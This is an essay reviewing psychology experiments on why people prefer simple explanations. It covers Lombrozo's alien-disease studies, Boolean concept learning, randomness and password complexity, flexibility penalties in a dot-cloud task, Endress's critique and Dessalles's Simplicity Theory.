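A single disease is simpler than two whether we count all the causes in an explanation or only those it leaves unexplained. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Pacer and Lombrozo designed two cases in which these counts differ. They kept the alien patient but changed what the diseases do. In the *chain*, Tritchet's disease causes both symptoms, and Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's. In the *diamond*, the symptoms appear only if an alien has both Tritchet's and Morad's disease. Hummel's disease can cause both of these diseases, or they can arise independently.

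| Case | Explanation | All causes | Unexplained causes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Hummel's caused Tritchet's | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain | Tritchet's, without Hummel's | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Diamond | Hummel's caused Tritchet's and Morad's | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond | Tritchet's and Morad's, without Hummel's | 2 | 2 | 17% |

The 36 participants split about evenly on whether to include Hummel's disease in the chain, and strongly preferred the three-cause explanation in the diamond. We would expect this if they cared about root simplicity, the number of causes left unexplained. If they had counted all causes, they should have left the disease out in both cases.

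We would also expect this if they cared only about probability. Suppose each disease arises by itself in one alien in ten, and Hummel's always causes the diseases it can cause. In the chain, the explanation with Hummel's has a probability of 0.1 and the one without it 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the odds are nearly even. In the diamond, the explanation with Hummel's still has a probability of 0.1, but the one without it requires two diseases to arise by themselves. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of the explanation with Hummel's.

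In a second experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed participants 120 aliens, in groups of ten for 3.5 seconds each, with marks for the diseases each alien had, so that people could see how often every combination occurred. People's choices followed these frequencies in the chain, but in the diamond they leaned towards Hummel's disease, as if they had started with a prior of 69% for it. In one condition, 36 aliens had the two diseases without Hummel's and 18 had them with it. If people had matched these odds, 33% would have chosen the explanation with Hummel's, but 69% did. About half of the people recruited failed the reading checks, which left 291 for the analysis, but looser checks gave much the same results.

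The reasons participants gave don't fit this pattern. Only 25 participants mentioned simplicity or the number of causes, and 22 of them did so to defend the explanation with fewer causes in total, which in the diamond is the one with more unexplained causes. So people who talk about simplicity seem to count all the causes, while the choices of the whole group follow the number of unexplained ones. Pacer and Lombrozo accept that root simplicity may not be what people mean by "simplicity", but defend the name because the concept resembles other ideas in philosophy and science.

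In a later experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo kept the odds at 2 to 1 against Hummel's disease and varied how reliably it caused the other two diseases. In one condition, 18 of the 19 aliens with Hummel's had both, and in another only 18 of 39 did. The more reliable the link, the more people chose Hummel's, although the number of unexplained causes stayed the same. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that a cause with reliable effects is worth remembering and telling others about, because it lets us predict several things at once and may let us prevent them with one treatment.

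They also tested whether choosing an explanation distorts people's memory of the evidence. Some people chose an explanation and then estimated how often they had seen each combination of diseases, while others made the estimates first. Where the frequencies did not favour Hummel's disease, people who chose it overestimated the evidence for it more if they had chosen before estimating, so committing to the explanation contributed to the distortion. More data may therefore not correct a simplicity prior, because people may misremember the data in the prior's favour.

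### When people prefer more causes

Outside these tasks the preference for simplicity can disappear or reverse. In 2017 Zemla and colleagues asked people to judge answers to everyday questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Simplicity did not predict which answers people thought were good, and people preferred explanations that mentioned more causes. The researchers suggested that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

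Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim got a similar result with rules that a computer had learned from data, such as a list of conditions for classifying a mushroom as poisonous. In about 3,000 judgements, online workers showed no strong preference for shorter rules and, in some subject areas, a weak preference for longer ones. Machine-learning researchers usually assume the opposite, that people find shorter rules easier to accept. Each extra condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases, but people can also see it as another reason to believe the conclusion.

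Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. On this view, people have no general preference for simple or complex explanations, and a fairly simple one suits the alien patient because the patient has only two symptoms.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, point out that the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule often favour different explanations. Suppose a plane crashes. One possible explanation is a failed landing system, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Another is that the wings and the engine both failed, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If either would certainly bring the plane down, the single cause is a thousand times as probable. Now suppose black smoke came from the engine before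 the crash. If a failed landing system would produce both smoke and a crash only once in 10,000 cases, while the two failures together would certainly produce both, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the two causes.

Few people can do such sums with real crashes. Johnson and colleagues think that people instead use two rules of thumb, taking an explanation with fewer causes to have a higher prior and one with more causes to fit the data better. They tested each rule separately, with elves in place of aliens. One group judged whether an elf picked at random was more likely to have one particular disease or two others, on a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases). The average was −2.2, in favour of one disease. Another group judged which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, and the average was 1.4, in favour of the elf with two diseases.

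If this is right, the preference for one cause should weaken when causes produce their effects unreliably, because then fit matters too, and it did weaken. When the diseases always caused their symptoms, people favoured the single disease by 3.8 points. They favoured it by 3.0 when each of the two diseases caused its symptom 90% of the time and the single disease caused both symptoms 80% of the time, which makes the fit about equal. With even less reliable diseases, they favoured it by 2.5. People's judgements also depended on the subject. For abnormal ultraviolet waves, they gave one cause a higher prior than two and saw no difference in fit. For social examples, such as a volleyball team with good teamwork and positive reinforcement, they saw no difference in priors but thought that two causes fitted better. Yet when Johnson and colleagues asked for the most likely explanation overall,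 people still favoured the single cause for social events, though less strongly.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on causal structure. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults one of three kinds of case. The preference for one cause was strongest when there were two separate effects to explain, as in the Zorg experiments. It was modest when there was one effect, which the two causes produced only by acting together. When either of the two causes was enough to produce the effect, people preferred the explanation with both. That preference need not be a mistake, because a second sufficient cause gives the effect another chance to occur. If each cause independently produces the effect 80% of the time, the two together produce it 96% of the time. When Liquin and Lombrozo specified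 equal base rates and likelihoods for the two explanations, the preference for simplicity weakened, and the preference for complexity sometimes reversed.

### How much of the preference is a judgement of probability?

Brooke-Wilson, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment*, modelled the main results from Pacer and Lombrozo and found that probability alone could explain one form of the bias. The made-up base rates above suggest how this might work without people valuing simplicity for its own sake. Before seeing any frequencies, a reasonable person would give odds of about 11 to 1 for Hummel's disease in the diamond and about even odds in the chain. Someone who didn't fully trust a display of ten aliens in 3.5 seconds would still give those odds some weight. This would bias them towards Hummel's in the diamond but not in the chain, as Pacer and Lombrozo found.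 The bias would also grow with the reliability of the link, because a disease that rarely causes the other two is a less probable explanation of them.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested the idea another way, by asking 233 people to estimate the prior and the likelihood of each explanation in cases like Treda's. The participants also rated either how probable or how satisfying each explanation was, given the symptoms. On average, they gave the single disease a prior of 33% and a likelihood of 81%, compared with 23% and 66% for two diseases. (Johnson and colleagues had found the opposite difference in likelihood. A further experiment reproduced both results, and the conflict was attributed partly to what the wording implied about whether the symptoms occur independently.) After a statistical correction for priors and likelihoods, the single disease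 was still rated 27 points higher on a 100-point scale.

People's estimates are noisy, so the correction may have missed something. In a second study, another 233 people received the priors and likelihoods as numbers, copied from the first group's answers. The advantage of the single disease fell to 13 points when they rated probability but remained at 24 when they rated satisfaction. People seem to rely on simplicity partly to avoid a hard calculation, but they also seem to find simple explanations satisfying for some other reason.

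But the first group set the prior for the complex explanation too high. If the diseases are independent and each has a 33% chance, two particular diseases have about an 11% chance of occurring together, less than half of what people said. This error is hard to reconcile with the view that a simplicity bias begins in the prior.

Part of the bias comes from overlooking the faults that an explanation requires to be absent. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor* (2024), describe a museum with old clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the slowness, and a winding malfunction causes only the skipping. The simple explanation in the question is that a clock has misplaced spring-plugs *and neither of the other faults*. If 80% of the clocks have each fault, independently of the others, this is true of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%,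 of all clocks. The complex explanation, that a clock has both other faults and no misplaced spring-plugs, is true of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. It is four times as probable because it requires only one common fault to be absent. The simple explanation looks more probable (80% against 64%) only if the absent faults are ignored.

People nevertheless favoured the single fault, by 1.1 points on a scale from −5 to 5. When the faults were rare and the single fault was more probable, they favoured it by 1.8. Among those whose answers allowed a comparison, 43% chose the single fault in every case, and only 14% changed their preference as they should have. People made this mistake less often when the absence of a cause affected the outcome. For example, suppose Machine A needs four ounces of oil, Machines B and C need two each, and exactly four ounces are missing from the store-room. People could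 hardly overlook that if A was refilled, B and C can't have been.

The same ambiguity affects Lombrozo's original experiment. Her odds of 10 to 1 against Tritchet's syndrome allow an alien with the syndrome to have the other diseases as well. If the answer means Tritchet's syndrome alone, the odds against it are about 290 to 1, because each of the other diseases affects more than 600 of the 750 aliens. The participants who chose this answer were either making a much larger error than the factor of four suggests or, more plausibly, not thinking about the other diseases.

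The evidence is mixed on whether people use simplicity as a lazy shortcut, as these errors suggest. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* (2025) reports two studies, with 766 people in all, in which those aiming for accuracy used simplicity more than those aiming for efficiency. People generally combined simplicity with information about probability instead of substituting it for that information, and those who used it gave slower but more accurate answers. This makes sense in most everyday cases, because the explanation with fewer causes is usually more probable. Relying on simplicity can therefore improve judgements on average and still produce large errors in experiments designed to make it fail.

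"Efficiency" can also describe the cause rather than the judgement. Jones's *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports research by Sehl, Friedman and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, in which people preferred fewer causes both when explaining an outcome and when trying to bring one about. They most liked causes that were common and reliable. This fits the finding that a reliable link makes Hummel's disease more attractive as an explanation, and it suggests that people judge explanations partly as they would judge tools.

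### Fewer causes, or less effort?

In nearly all these experiments, the explanation with more causes is also harder to think about. It has more unfamiliar names, participants have to match each disease to its symptom, and judging its probability means multiplying two numbers. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether people dislike the extra cause itself or the effort of thinking about it.

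*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, a later preprint, separates the number of causes from ease of processing. In its studies, the bias towards simple explanations disappeared when the complex explanation had a more accessible description, and also after people had seen several similar scenarios, although the number of causes stayed the same. People's priors did not show the bias either, and instead favoured the complex explanation because of mathematical errors. The preprint concludes that people may prefer explanations that are easier to process, rather than explanations with fewer causes as such.

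This casts doubt on the earlier reading of Lombrozo's factor of four as a prior, for two reasons. First, a prior about the number of causes should not depend on how someone words the explanation. Second, if people's stated priors lean the other way, as they already seemed to in the figures of 33% and 23%, the bias must enter later, when people combine the prior with the evidence or decide what feels right.

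In Lombrozo's last experiment, telling people that 73 aliens had both of the other diseases reduced the share who chose the single disease from 61% to 17%. She took this as evidence that people stop favouring simplicity once they know the probabilities. But the same sentence also spared them a multiplication and presented the two diseases as one group of aliens. Both changes make a complex explanation easier to think about, which may have contributed to the drop.

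The new reading has some independent support. Endress (2022), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues from research on perception, learning and reasoning that formal complexity generally has little to do with what people find easy to learn. He thinks people prefer simpler hypotheses only when they are also easier to process. He adds that scientists have sometimes preferred a more complex theory because it made their calculations easier.

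It is less clear whether ease of processing can also explain root simplicity. In the diamond, the explanation without Hummel's disease states that Treda "does not have Hummel's disease, and independently developed" the other two. The effort of reading this denial might put people off, but it can't account for the difference between the diamond and the chain, because the corresponding explanation in the chain contains the same denial and slightly more than half of the participants chose it. The difference must come from having to imagine two diseases that happen to arrive together, which only the diamond requires. Such a coincidence is harder to think through, but it is also less probable and leaves one more cause unexplained. Separating these possible reasons would require rewording the diamond, as the preprint did with the simpler cases.

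The theory also risks being circular, because it can't fail if researchers call an explanation easy to process whenever people prefer it. They would need a separate measure of effort, such as reading time or the number of errors in a comprehension test, taken before anyone chooses an explanation. The findings on accuracy are another difficulty for the theory, because people who rely on ease should do so most when they want to be quick. The two preprints may be about different things, since people can use the number of causes deliberately, as evidence about probability, and also have an unintended bias against whatever is hard to follow.

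### Counting causes and counting bits

None of these studies measures program length, and nobody has estimated the shortest programs for the explanations they compare. We can still work out description lengths for Treda's diseases in a simple code, but the result depends on which code we use.

In the condition where two diseases are ten times as probable as one, Tritchet's syndrome affects one alien in 15, so naming it in an efficient code takes log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. Morad's disease and the Humel infection each affect more than 600 of the 750 aliens, so naming both takes about 0.6 bits. The explanation with two causes is therefore 3.3 bits shorter, which corresponds to the odds of 10 to 1. But in a code that gives every disease a name of the same length, the explanation with one cause takes half as many bits. Counting causes is therefore the same as measuring description length in a code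 that ignores how common things are. The people who chose Tritchet's syndrome may have been using such a code, although it doesn't reflect the base rates.

Neither code describes the diseases themselves. A program that produced Treda's symptoms would have to specify what goes wrong in an alien's body. A syndrome that attacks both minttels and skin might need a longer program than two diseases that each damage one organ simply. The stories don't describe any mechanism, so there is nothing for K to measure. Pacer and Lombrozo acknowledge that they counted causes without considering how complex each one was. They also doubt that Kolmogorov complexity is the right measure for explanations, because it contains no information about the effects of interventions.

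How causes work does seem to matter to people. In a 2023 experiment included in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's survey, Zemla and colleagues told participants about the mechanisms, and the preference for fewer causes weakened or gave way to a preference for more. This would be worth testing with hypotheses like Heinlein's witch. If she both turned the milk sour and made the coins alternate, she would be a single unexplained cause. That would make her as simple as possible by the measure that best fits people's choices, which counts unexplained causes and adds nothing for the workings of her mind.

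## How well do formal measures predict what people find simple?

Explanations in words have no agreed program length, but logical rules, sequences of symbols and geometric shapes have formal scores that psychologists can compare with what people learn, choose or believe. In 2003 the psychologist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi proposed simplicity as a unifying principle for cognitive science. On this view, the mind looks for the shortest description of what it perceives or learns. Dessalles (2011), in *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance*, takes an example from Chater's earlier work. When one shape partly covers another, people see the hidden part as the simplest continuation of what is visible, although it could look like anything.

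### Logical rules and their shortest formulas

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested the idea with pictures of amoebas. The amoebas differed in three or four features of their nuclei, such as size and shading, each with two possible values. A logical rule determined which amoebas belonged to a species. Participants saw all the amoebas, separated into members and non-members, for 10 to 20 seconds, and then classified them one at a time.

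Feldman scored each rule by its *Boolean complexity*, the number of times features appear in the shortest equivalent formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". Features appear four times in "large and dark, or large and light", but it means the same as "large", so its complexity is 1. The 215 participants learned rules of 41 types, and their accuracy fell as complexity rose. They also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled "examples", although swapping the labels doesn't change the length of the formula. Together, complexity and labelling explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

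The labelling effect could explain the old finding that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. Of the four combinations of size and shading, "large and dark" covers one and "large or dark" covers three. Both rules separate one combination from the other three, and they differ only in which group counts as the examples.

Feldman's most striking result concerned six types of rule that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961. His formulas for the six types have 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 mentions, which exactly matches their order of difficulty for people. The table restates the rules for amoebas that are large or small, dark or light, and round or square. Its last two columns give the true minimum number of mentions, first using Feldman's three logical terms and then adding "exactly one of" as a fourth.

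| Rule | Difficulty for people (1 = easiest) | Mentions in Feldman's formula | Fewest possible | Fewest with "exactly one of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large and dark, or small and light | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Round and light, or square and small | 3–5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| At most one of large, dark and round | 3–5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Large if and only if both dark and round | 3–5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
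| None or two of large, dark and round | 6 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The exact match is partly an accident. No practical method finds the shortest formula in every case, so Feldman used shortcuts such as factoring, which missed a shorter formula for two of the rules. For "round and light, or square and small", his formula amounts to "small and not both dark and round, or large and light and round", which mentions features six times instead of four. When scored by its shortest formula, this rule ties with "large and dark, or small and light", which people find easier. The three rules that people find about equally hard also get different scores. The easiest and hardest rules keep their places in the order.

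The match also depends on which logical terms the measure treats as basic. Adding "exactly one of" to the basic terms removes the tie. But the rule that people find hardest then needs only three mentions, while two rules that they find easier need more.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important within its restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended the approach to two-dimensional categories, some regular and some highly irregular, and reported that description length gave a good account of how well people learned them.

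### Working out the basic terms from what people learn

The length of a description depends on which terms are basic, and *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) uses this to study which terms are basic in human thought. If "exactly one of" were a basic term, "exactly one of red and square" would be as short as "red or square", and people should find the two equally easy. If people find "red or square" easier, that is evidence that "exactly one of" is not a basic term.

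In an online experiment, 1,596 people tried to learn one or more of 108 concepts, each presented as the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". They saw a set of one to five coloured shapes, guessed which ones were wudsy, and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen during the next set. There were 25 sets, and any mistake meant a five-second wait. Some concepts were as simple as "blue", while others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a blue object".

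For each candidate list of basic terms, Piantadosi and colleagues built a model learner. Its prior favours rules that are short in those terms, and it updates by Bayes' rule after each set, allowing for some errors and forgetting. Very different lists can express the same rules. If "not both" is the only logical term, "A or B" has to be written as "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", so a learner who thought in this language would find "or" complicated.

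A rich and partly redundant list of logical terms fitted people's answers best. The best list also included "there exists" and "for all" when these refer to objects, but not when they refer to properties of objects. The number of terms in a rule did not fully explain its difficulty. People found "circle and blue" easier than "circle or blue", which a model can allow for by giving "and" a higher prior than "or". They also found "blue or green" easier than "circle or blue", perhaps because "blue or green" requires attention only to colour. The length of a rule in English was a poor guide to its difficulty. For example, "exactly one element is blue" is short, but it was in the hardest third of the concepts.

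This evidence is somewhat circular, because the researchers inferred the language from the same kind of behaviour it was meant to predict. They guarded against this by fitting each model to one sequence of examples per concept and testing it on another. But both sequences taught the same 108 concepts, which the researchers had chosen by hand. The test therefore shows that the inferred language predicts how people learn these concepts from new examples, but not whether it would predict the difficulty of new concepts.

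### Which sequences look random?

People tend to think that a family is less likely to have eight children in the order GGGGBBBB than in the order GGBGBBGB, where G is a girl and B a boy. But if girls and boys are equally likely, each exact order has a probability of 1 in 256. Saillenfest and Dessalles, in *Some Probability Judgments may Rely on Complexity Assessments*, attribute the error to description length, as Herbert Simon had in 1972. The first order has a short description, "four girls, then four boys", while the second has no description much shorter than the list itself.

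People may instead be judging whether chance produced the sequence at all, which is a sensible question. Under chance, any particular sequence of n births has probability 2⁻ⁿ. A simple process might produce the same sequence with probability 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence then favours the simple process over chance by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻ᴷ. A sequence of eight births with a five-bit program favours the simple process by 8 to 1, while one that needs all eight bits favours neither. On this account, a sequence looks random when its shortest program is about as long as the sequence itself.

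Formal measures are hard to test on short sequences because the choice of reference machine matters most there. In an ordinary programming language, even the command to print something takes more than eight bits. Researchers can instead design a small language that contains the patterns they expect people to notice. Dessalles and Sileno did this for passwords in *Simplicity Bias in Human-generated Data*, using six operations such as repeating, counting up and mirroring. Operations, numbers and letters that come later in their lists take more bits, so 333333 takes one bit more than 111111.

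| Password | Estimated complexity in bits | Rank by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 111111 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 333333 | 9.8 | 28 |
| 123456 | 10.4 | 1 |
| 121212 | 11.6 | 48 |
| abc123 | 18.2 | 11 |
| qwerty | 36.5 | 3 |
| iloveyou | 42.5 | 8 |

The estimates are far too high for "qwerty" and "iloveyou", because the program has no information about keyboard layouts or dictionary words. Even among the patterns it can recognise, its estimates predict little about which are most popular. The estimated complexity of the most popular password differs from that of the 48th by only 1.2 bits. Dessalles and Sileno acknowledge that the correlation is hardly visible among popular passwords, but say it would be obvious if the comparison included good passwords, which are complex and rarely used by more than one person.

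The formal measures had similar trouble with numbers. Search engines find many more pages for round numbers such as 1000 than for their neighbours, but the password program scored 1111, 1234 and 1001 as simpler than 1000. A second model assumes that people locate other numbers by reference to round ones. It overestimated the simplicity of 500, 1000 and 1500 and underestimated that of other multiples of ten. These scores can separate patterned items from patternless ones, but they are much worse at ranking the patterned items by simplicity.

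### Dots, lines and the flexibility penalty

While these studies concern description length, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the other main formal measure, the flexibility penalty, in *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*. They calculated how large the penalty should be in a simple visual task and then measured how large it was for people.

Participants saw two shapes, one above the other, and a cloud of ten red dots. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds. The computer had chosen one shape at random, chosen a random point on it and scattered the dots around that point. Participants had to say which shape the dots came from. Since both shapes were equally probable beforehand, an ideal observer would apply only the flexibility penalty, without a simplicity prior.

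Suppose one shape is a single point and the other is a line whose length is one standard deviation of the scatter. The centre of the dots lies halfway between the point and the middle of the line, so the best position on the line fits the dots as well as the point does. But the flower could have been anywhere on the line, and the other positions fit less well. Averaged over the whole line, the probability of the dots is about 70% of its value at the best position. The odds are therefore 1.4 to 1 in favour of the point, although someone who compared only distances would be indifferent.

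With enough data, the logarithm of this average is approximately the logarithm of the best fit minus four penalties. Piasini and colleagues derived one of these, the boundary penalty, and the other three were already in the literature. They designed a pair of shapes to isolate each penalty and tested about 50 people on each pair, 202 in all. They then used a regression to measure how strongly each penalty affected people's choices, relative to the effect of goodness of fit. A value of 0 means people ignored the penalty, and 1 means they gave it the optimal weight.

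| Penalty | What it counts against a shape | Shapes compared | Sensitivity when asked for the source | Sensitivity when asked for the nearest shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | More adjustable numbers | A point and a line | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | The best position is at an end, and the rest leads away from the dots | A horizontal and a vertical line of equal length | 1.12 | 0.89 |
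| Volume | More distinguishable positions | A line and another three times as long | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | The fit worsens quickly on either side of the best position | Two curves of equal length, one bending around the ambiguous dots and one bending away | 2.21 | 2.27 |

A sensitivity of 0.23 means that people applied the penalty's factor raised to the power 0.23. If two lines fit equally well and one is three times as long, the volume penalty favours the shorter line by 3 to 1, but people behaved as if it were 3^0.23, or about 1.3 to 1. In the example with the point and the line, the approximation gives odds of 1.26 to 1, and the exact odds are 1.4 to 1. A sensitivity of 4.66 raises the approximate odds to about 2.9 to 1, so people were too reluctant to choose the line by either standard.

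Participants could hardly have learned these preferences during the experiment, because applying the penalties correctly gained only about five more right answers in 500 trials than ignoring them, and they saw their scores only after every hundred trials. Participants differed a good deal, and those further from the optimum were less accurate, most clearly for dimensionality and robustness. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 60% or 70%, depending on the shapes, so the results cover only people who could do the task reasonably well.

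A second group of 201 people saw the same displays but only had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. The penalties can only cause mistakes on this question, but people applied them anyway (last column of the table). Sensitivity to dimensionality was half as large as in the first group, though both estimates are imprecise, and the other three sensitivities hardly differed. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people can't tell exactly which position on a shape is nearest and so average over several positions without meaning to.

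They also trained artificial neural networks on both versions of the task. Fifty networks that learned to identify the source developed nearly optimal sensitivities to all four penalties, while fifty that learned to pick the nearest shape had sensitivities close to zero. The researchers conclude that simplicity preferences are an inherent part of how people interpret uncertain information, whereas these networks have them only if training rewards them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because people had a short tutorial and five scores, while the networks had 250,000 training trials with the correct answers. People might also lose the bias with that much feedback.

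Piasini and colleagues suggest that human weights are so uneven because people give more weight to features that are easy to compute. Anyone can see that a point has no adjustable position and a line has one, whereas computing volume in general requires adding up every possibility that a hypothesis allows. But in a reply included in the public reviews of *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*, the researchers weaken this suggestion by pointing out that volume in this task is just the length of the line, which may not be hard to compute. Participants could presumably see that one line was three times as long as the other, but they made little use of this difference.

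One reviewer also objected that the experiment used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that the boundary and robustness penalties vary with the position of the dots, so even one pair tests a range of values. They acknowledged that dimensionality and volume take only two values each. The two most extreme sensitivities, 4.66 and 0.23, are therefore based on the fewest values. With that caveat, people seem to penalise the same features as the formal measure but weight them differently.

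### Is formal simplicity unrelated to ease of learning?

Endress argues from examples in perception, animal learning and language that formal simplicity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn.

People notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they notice that it consists of a shape and its copy, even though making the symmetrical figure takes an extra step, which is to reverse the copy as well as move it. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but find it hard or impossible to associate a taste with pain or a sound with sickness. Formally, all four associations are the same operation, linking one event to another.

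His most detailed case is repetition. Seven-month-old babies who hear "ledidi" and "wijeje" pick up the pattern and recognise it in "bapopo", which has new syllables. Adults learn repetition patterns in vowels but not in consonants, while rats learn both equally well. Adults also fail to learn repetition patterns in parts of speech, such as noun, noun, verb, even though they can tell nouns from verbs, learn other sequences of nouns and verbs, and learn repetitions of categories such as animals and clothes.

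Of these cases, symmetry is the weakest evidence against formal measures. It counts as more complex only in a language that builds a reflection out of simpler steps, and the visual system may well have reflection as a single basic operation. Taste aversion also fits a description-length account if an animal's code has a short codeword for "this taste made me ill" and a long one for "this taste hurt me". Such a code would be efficient, because food causes sickness much more often than it causes wounds. But the code then only restates what the animal finds easy to learn, and evolution explains why the animal learns it easily.

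Another of Endress's objections also depends on the choice of basic operations. He describes a program by Brent and Cartwright that finds words in continuous speech by minimising description length. For "thedogbitesthedog", a simplified version adds up the number of words in the vocabulary, the letters in those words and the words needed to write the sequence. The total is 35 (9 + 9 + 17) if every letter is a word, 19 (1 + 17 + 1) if the whole sequence is one word, and 16 (2 + 11 + 3) if the words are "thedog" and "bites". The method chooses the lowest total, so here it picks out sensible units. But Endress calculates that a learner who hears "dog" 60 times in a row and then "pig" 60 times, which takes about a minute, should acquire the words "dogdogdog" and "pigpigpig", and even longer words after more repetitions. This absurd result arises because the code has no instruction for repeating.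 If the code could express "dog, 60 times", there would be no reason to store anything longer than "dog".

The failure with nouns and verbs is harder to reconcile with description length. If a person's mental language has terms for "noun", "verb" and "the same again", the person can combine them into a rule no longer than the one for animals and clothes. Description length therefore predicts the failure only if the language does not allow this particular combination. A few such restrictions would be a discovery about the mind, but if every domain needs its own, description length no longer explains much.

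Endress extends his criticism to the flexibility penalty. In one experiment, Blanchard and colleagues asked people to classify spotted animals as "velmos" or "zorgits". The more different numbers of spots a zorgit could have, the less willing people were to call an animal a zorgit, as the penalty requires. Endress attributes this to the difficulty of picturing a species with a hundred possible numbers of spots. The dot-cloud results partly support him, because a long line is as easy to picture as a short one and people hardly penalised it. But they penalised the boundary almost optimally, and it is difficult to see why a vertical line should be harder to process than a horizontal one of the same length.

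In Xu and Tenenbaum's word-learning experiments, people who see one Dalmatian called a "fep" conclude that the word means "dog", but after three Dalmatians they conclude that it means "Dalmatian". If there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, a randomly chosen "fep" is ten times as likely to be any particular Dalmatian under the narrower meaning, and three independent examples are a thousand times as likely. Endress objects that learners don't know how many dogs there are, and might just be surprised that all three are Dalmatians. He also shows that a model that compares how similar the animals are makes the same qualitative prediction. The experiment is therefore consistent with the flexibility penalty but isn't strong evidence for it.

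Endress grants that one could infer the mind's basic operations from what people find easy, but says that researchers don't usually use Kolmogorov complexity this way. Piantadosi and colleagues do nearly this for logical rules. Endress's cases are strong evidence against using program length in an arbitrary language to predict how easily people learn. But calling the two "generally unrelated" is too strong, because formula length and labelling explained half the variation among Feldman's rules. Most of Endress's examples apply one operation in different domains, while Feldman compared different rules about the same few features. A single set of basic terms can predict ease of learning fairly well within one domain, but it doesn't carry over to others.

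### Simplicity relative to an observer

Jean-Louis Dessalles builds this dependence into his theory. In Dessalles (2008), *Simplicity Theory*, the reference machine is the observer, with all of that person's knowledge and abilities. A phone number is therefore simpler for its owner, who has memorised it, than for a stranger. Because people have limited time and computing power, the theory uses the shortest description that the person can find. This avoids the problem that no program can compute K for every string.

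The theory contains two complexities. The *generation complexity* of an event is the length of the shortest set of choices that would make the world produce it, given what the observer believes about how the world works. The *description complexity* is the length of the observer's shortest description that singles it out. *Unexpectedness* is the difference:

unexpectedness = generation complexity − description complexity

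Dessalles assigns every draw in a lottery with six numbers from 1 to 49 a generation complexity of 6 × log₂ 49, or about 34 bits. The unexpectedness U of a draw is this figure minus the number of bits needed to describe the draw. An ordinary draw takes about 34 bits to describe, so its unexpectedness is near zero. The draw 1-2-3-4-5-6 can be described as "the first six numbers", which might take 10 bits, so its unexpectedness is 24 bits. Dessalles converts U into a felt probability of 2⁻ᵁ, which is how probable an event seems once it has happened. These values can add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities in the usual sense.

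Because the theory uses two complexities, it can explain two facts that seem to conflict. A complicated explanation seems improbable because its generation complexity is high, while a very regular lottery draw seems improbable because its description complexity is low. The theory also covers what people consider worth telling. Dessalles estimates that it takes 11 bits to specify the week in which a 40-year-old woman dies, and 33 bits to single her out from everyone alive. The unexpectedness of her death is then 11 − 33 = −22, so it is of no interest to a distant stranger. If she is one of the observer's eight neighbours, singling her out takes only 3 bits, and the unexpectedness is 11 − 3 = +8.

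It is less clear that the theory predicts anything before researchers know what people think. They could easily adjust the observer's machine until it gives the right answer. The theory has other flexible parts. An unusually complex object counts as simple, because "the most complex one" is a short description. Saillenfest and Dessalles also allow people judging what is "probable" to consider either unexpectedness or generation complexity alone. People find it more probable that a former Green activist drives a big SUV that runs on liquefied gas than that he drives a big SUV, which breaks the rules of probability. According to the theory, this is because the SUV that runs on liquefied gas is less unexpected. Mentioning that the SUV is red does not change the unexpectedness, so the theory uses generation complexity to explain why people may judge a red SUV less probable than an SUV.

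Saillenfest and Dessalles derived one set of predictions before collecting data. They asked 352 people about a story in which Ms Schmidt accuses Mr Durand of copying a passage from her book, and had them choose the details that made plagiarism more likely. Under their theory, plagiarism should seem more likely when the match between the books is easier to describe relative to the text it explains. They therefore predicted that people would choose a long passage in one piece, short books, and a passage near the beginning of each book, since small page numbers take fewer bits to specify.

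Participants' choices agreed with most of these predictions, but ordinary probability theory also predicts the effects of a long passage and short books. Only the page numbers clearly separate the two theories, and there the result was mixed. People thought plagiarism more likely when the passage was on page 5 of Durand's book than when it was on page 122. Whether it was on page 3 or page 43 of Schmidt's book made no statistically significant difference.

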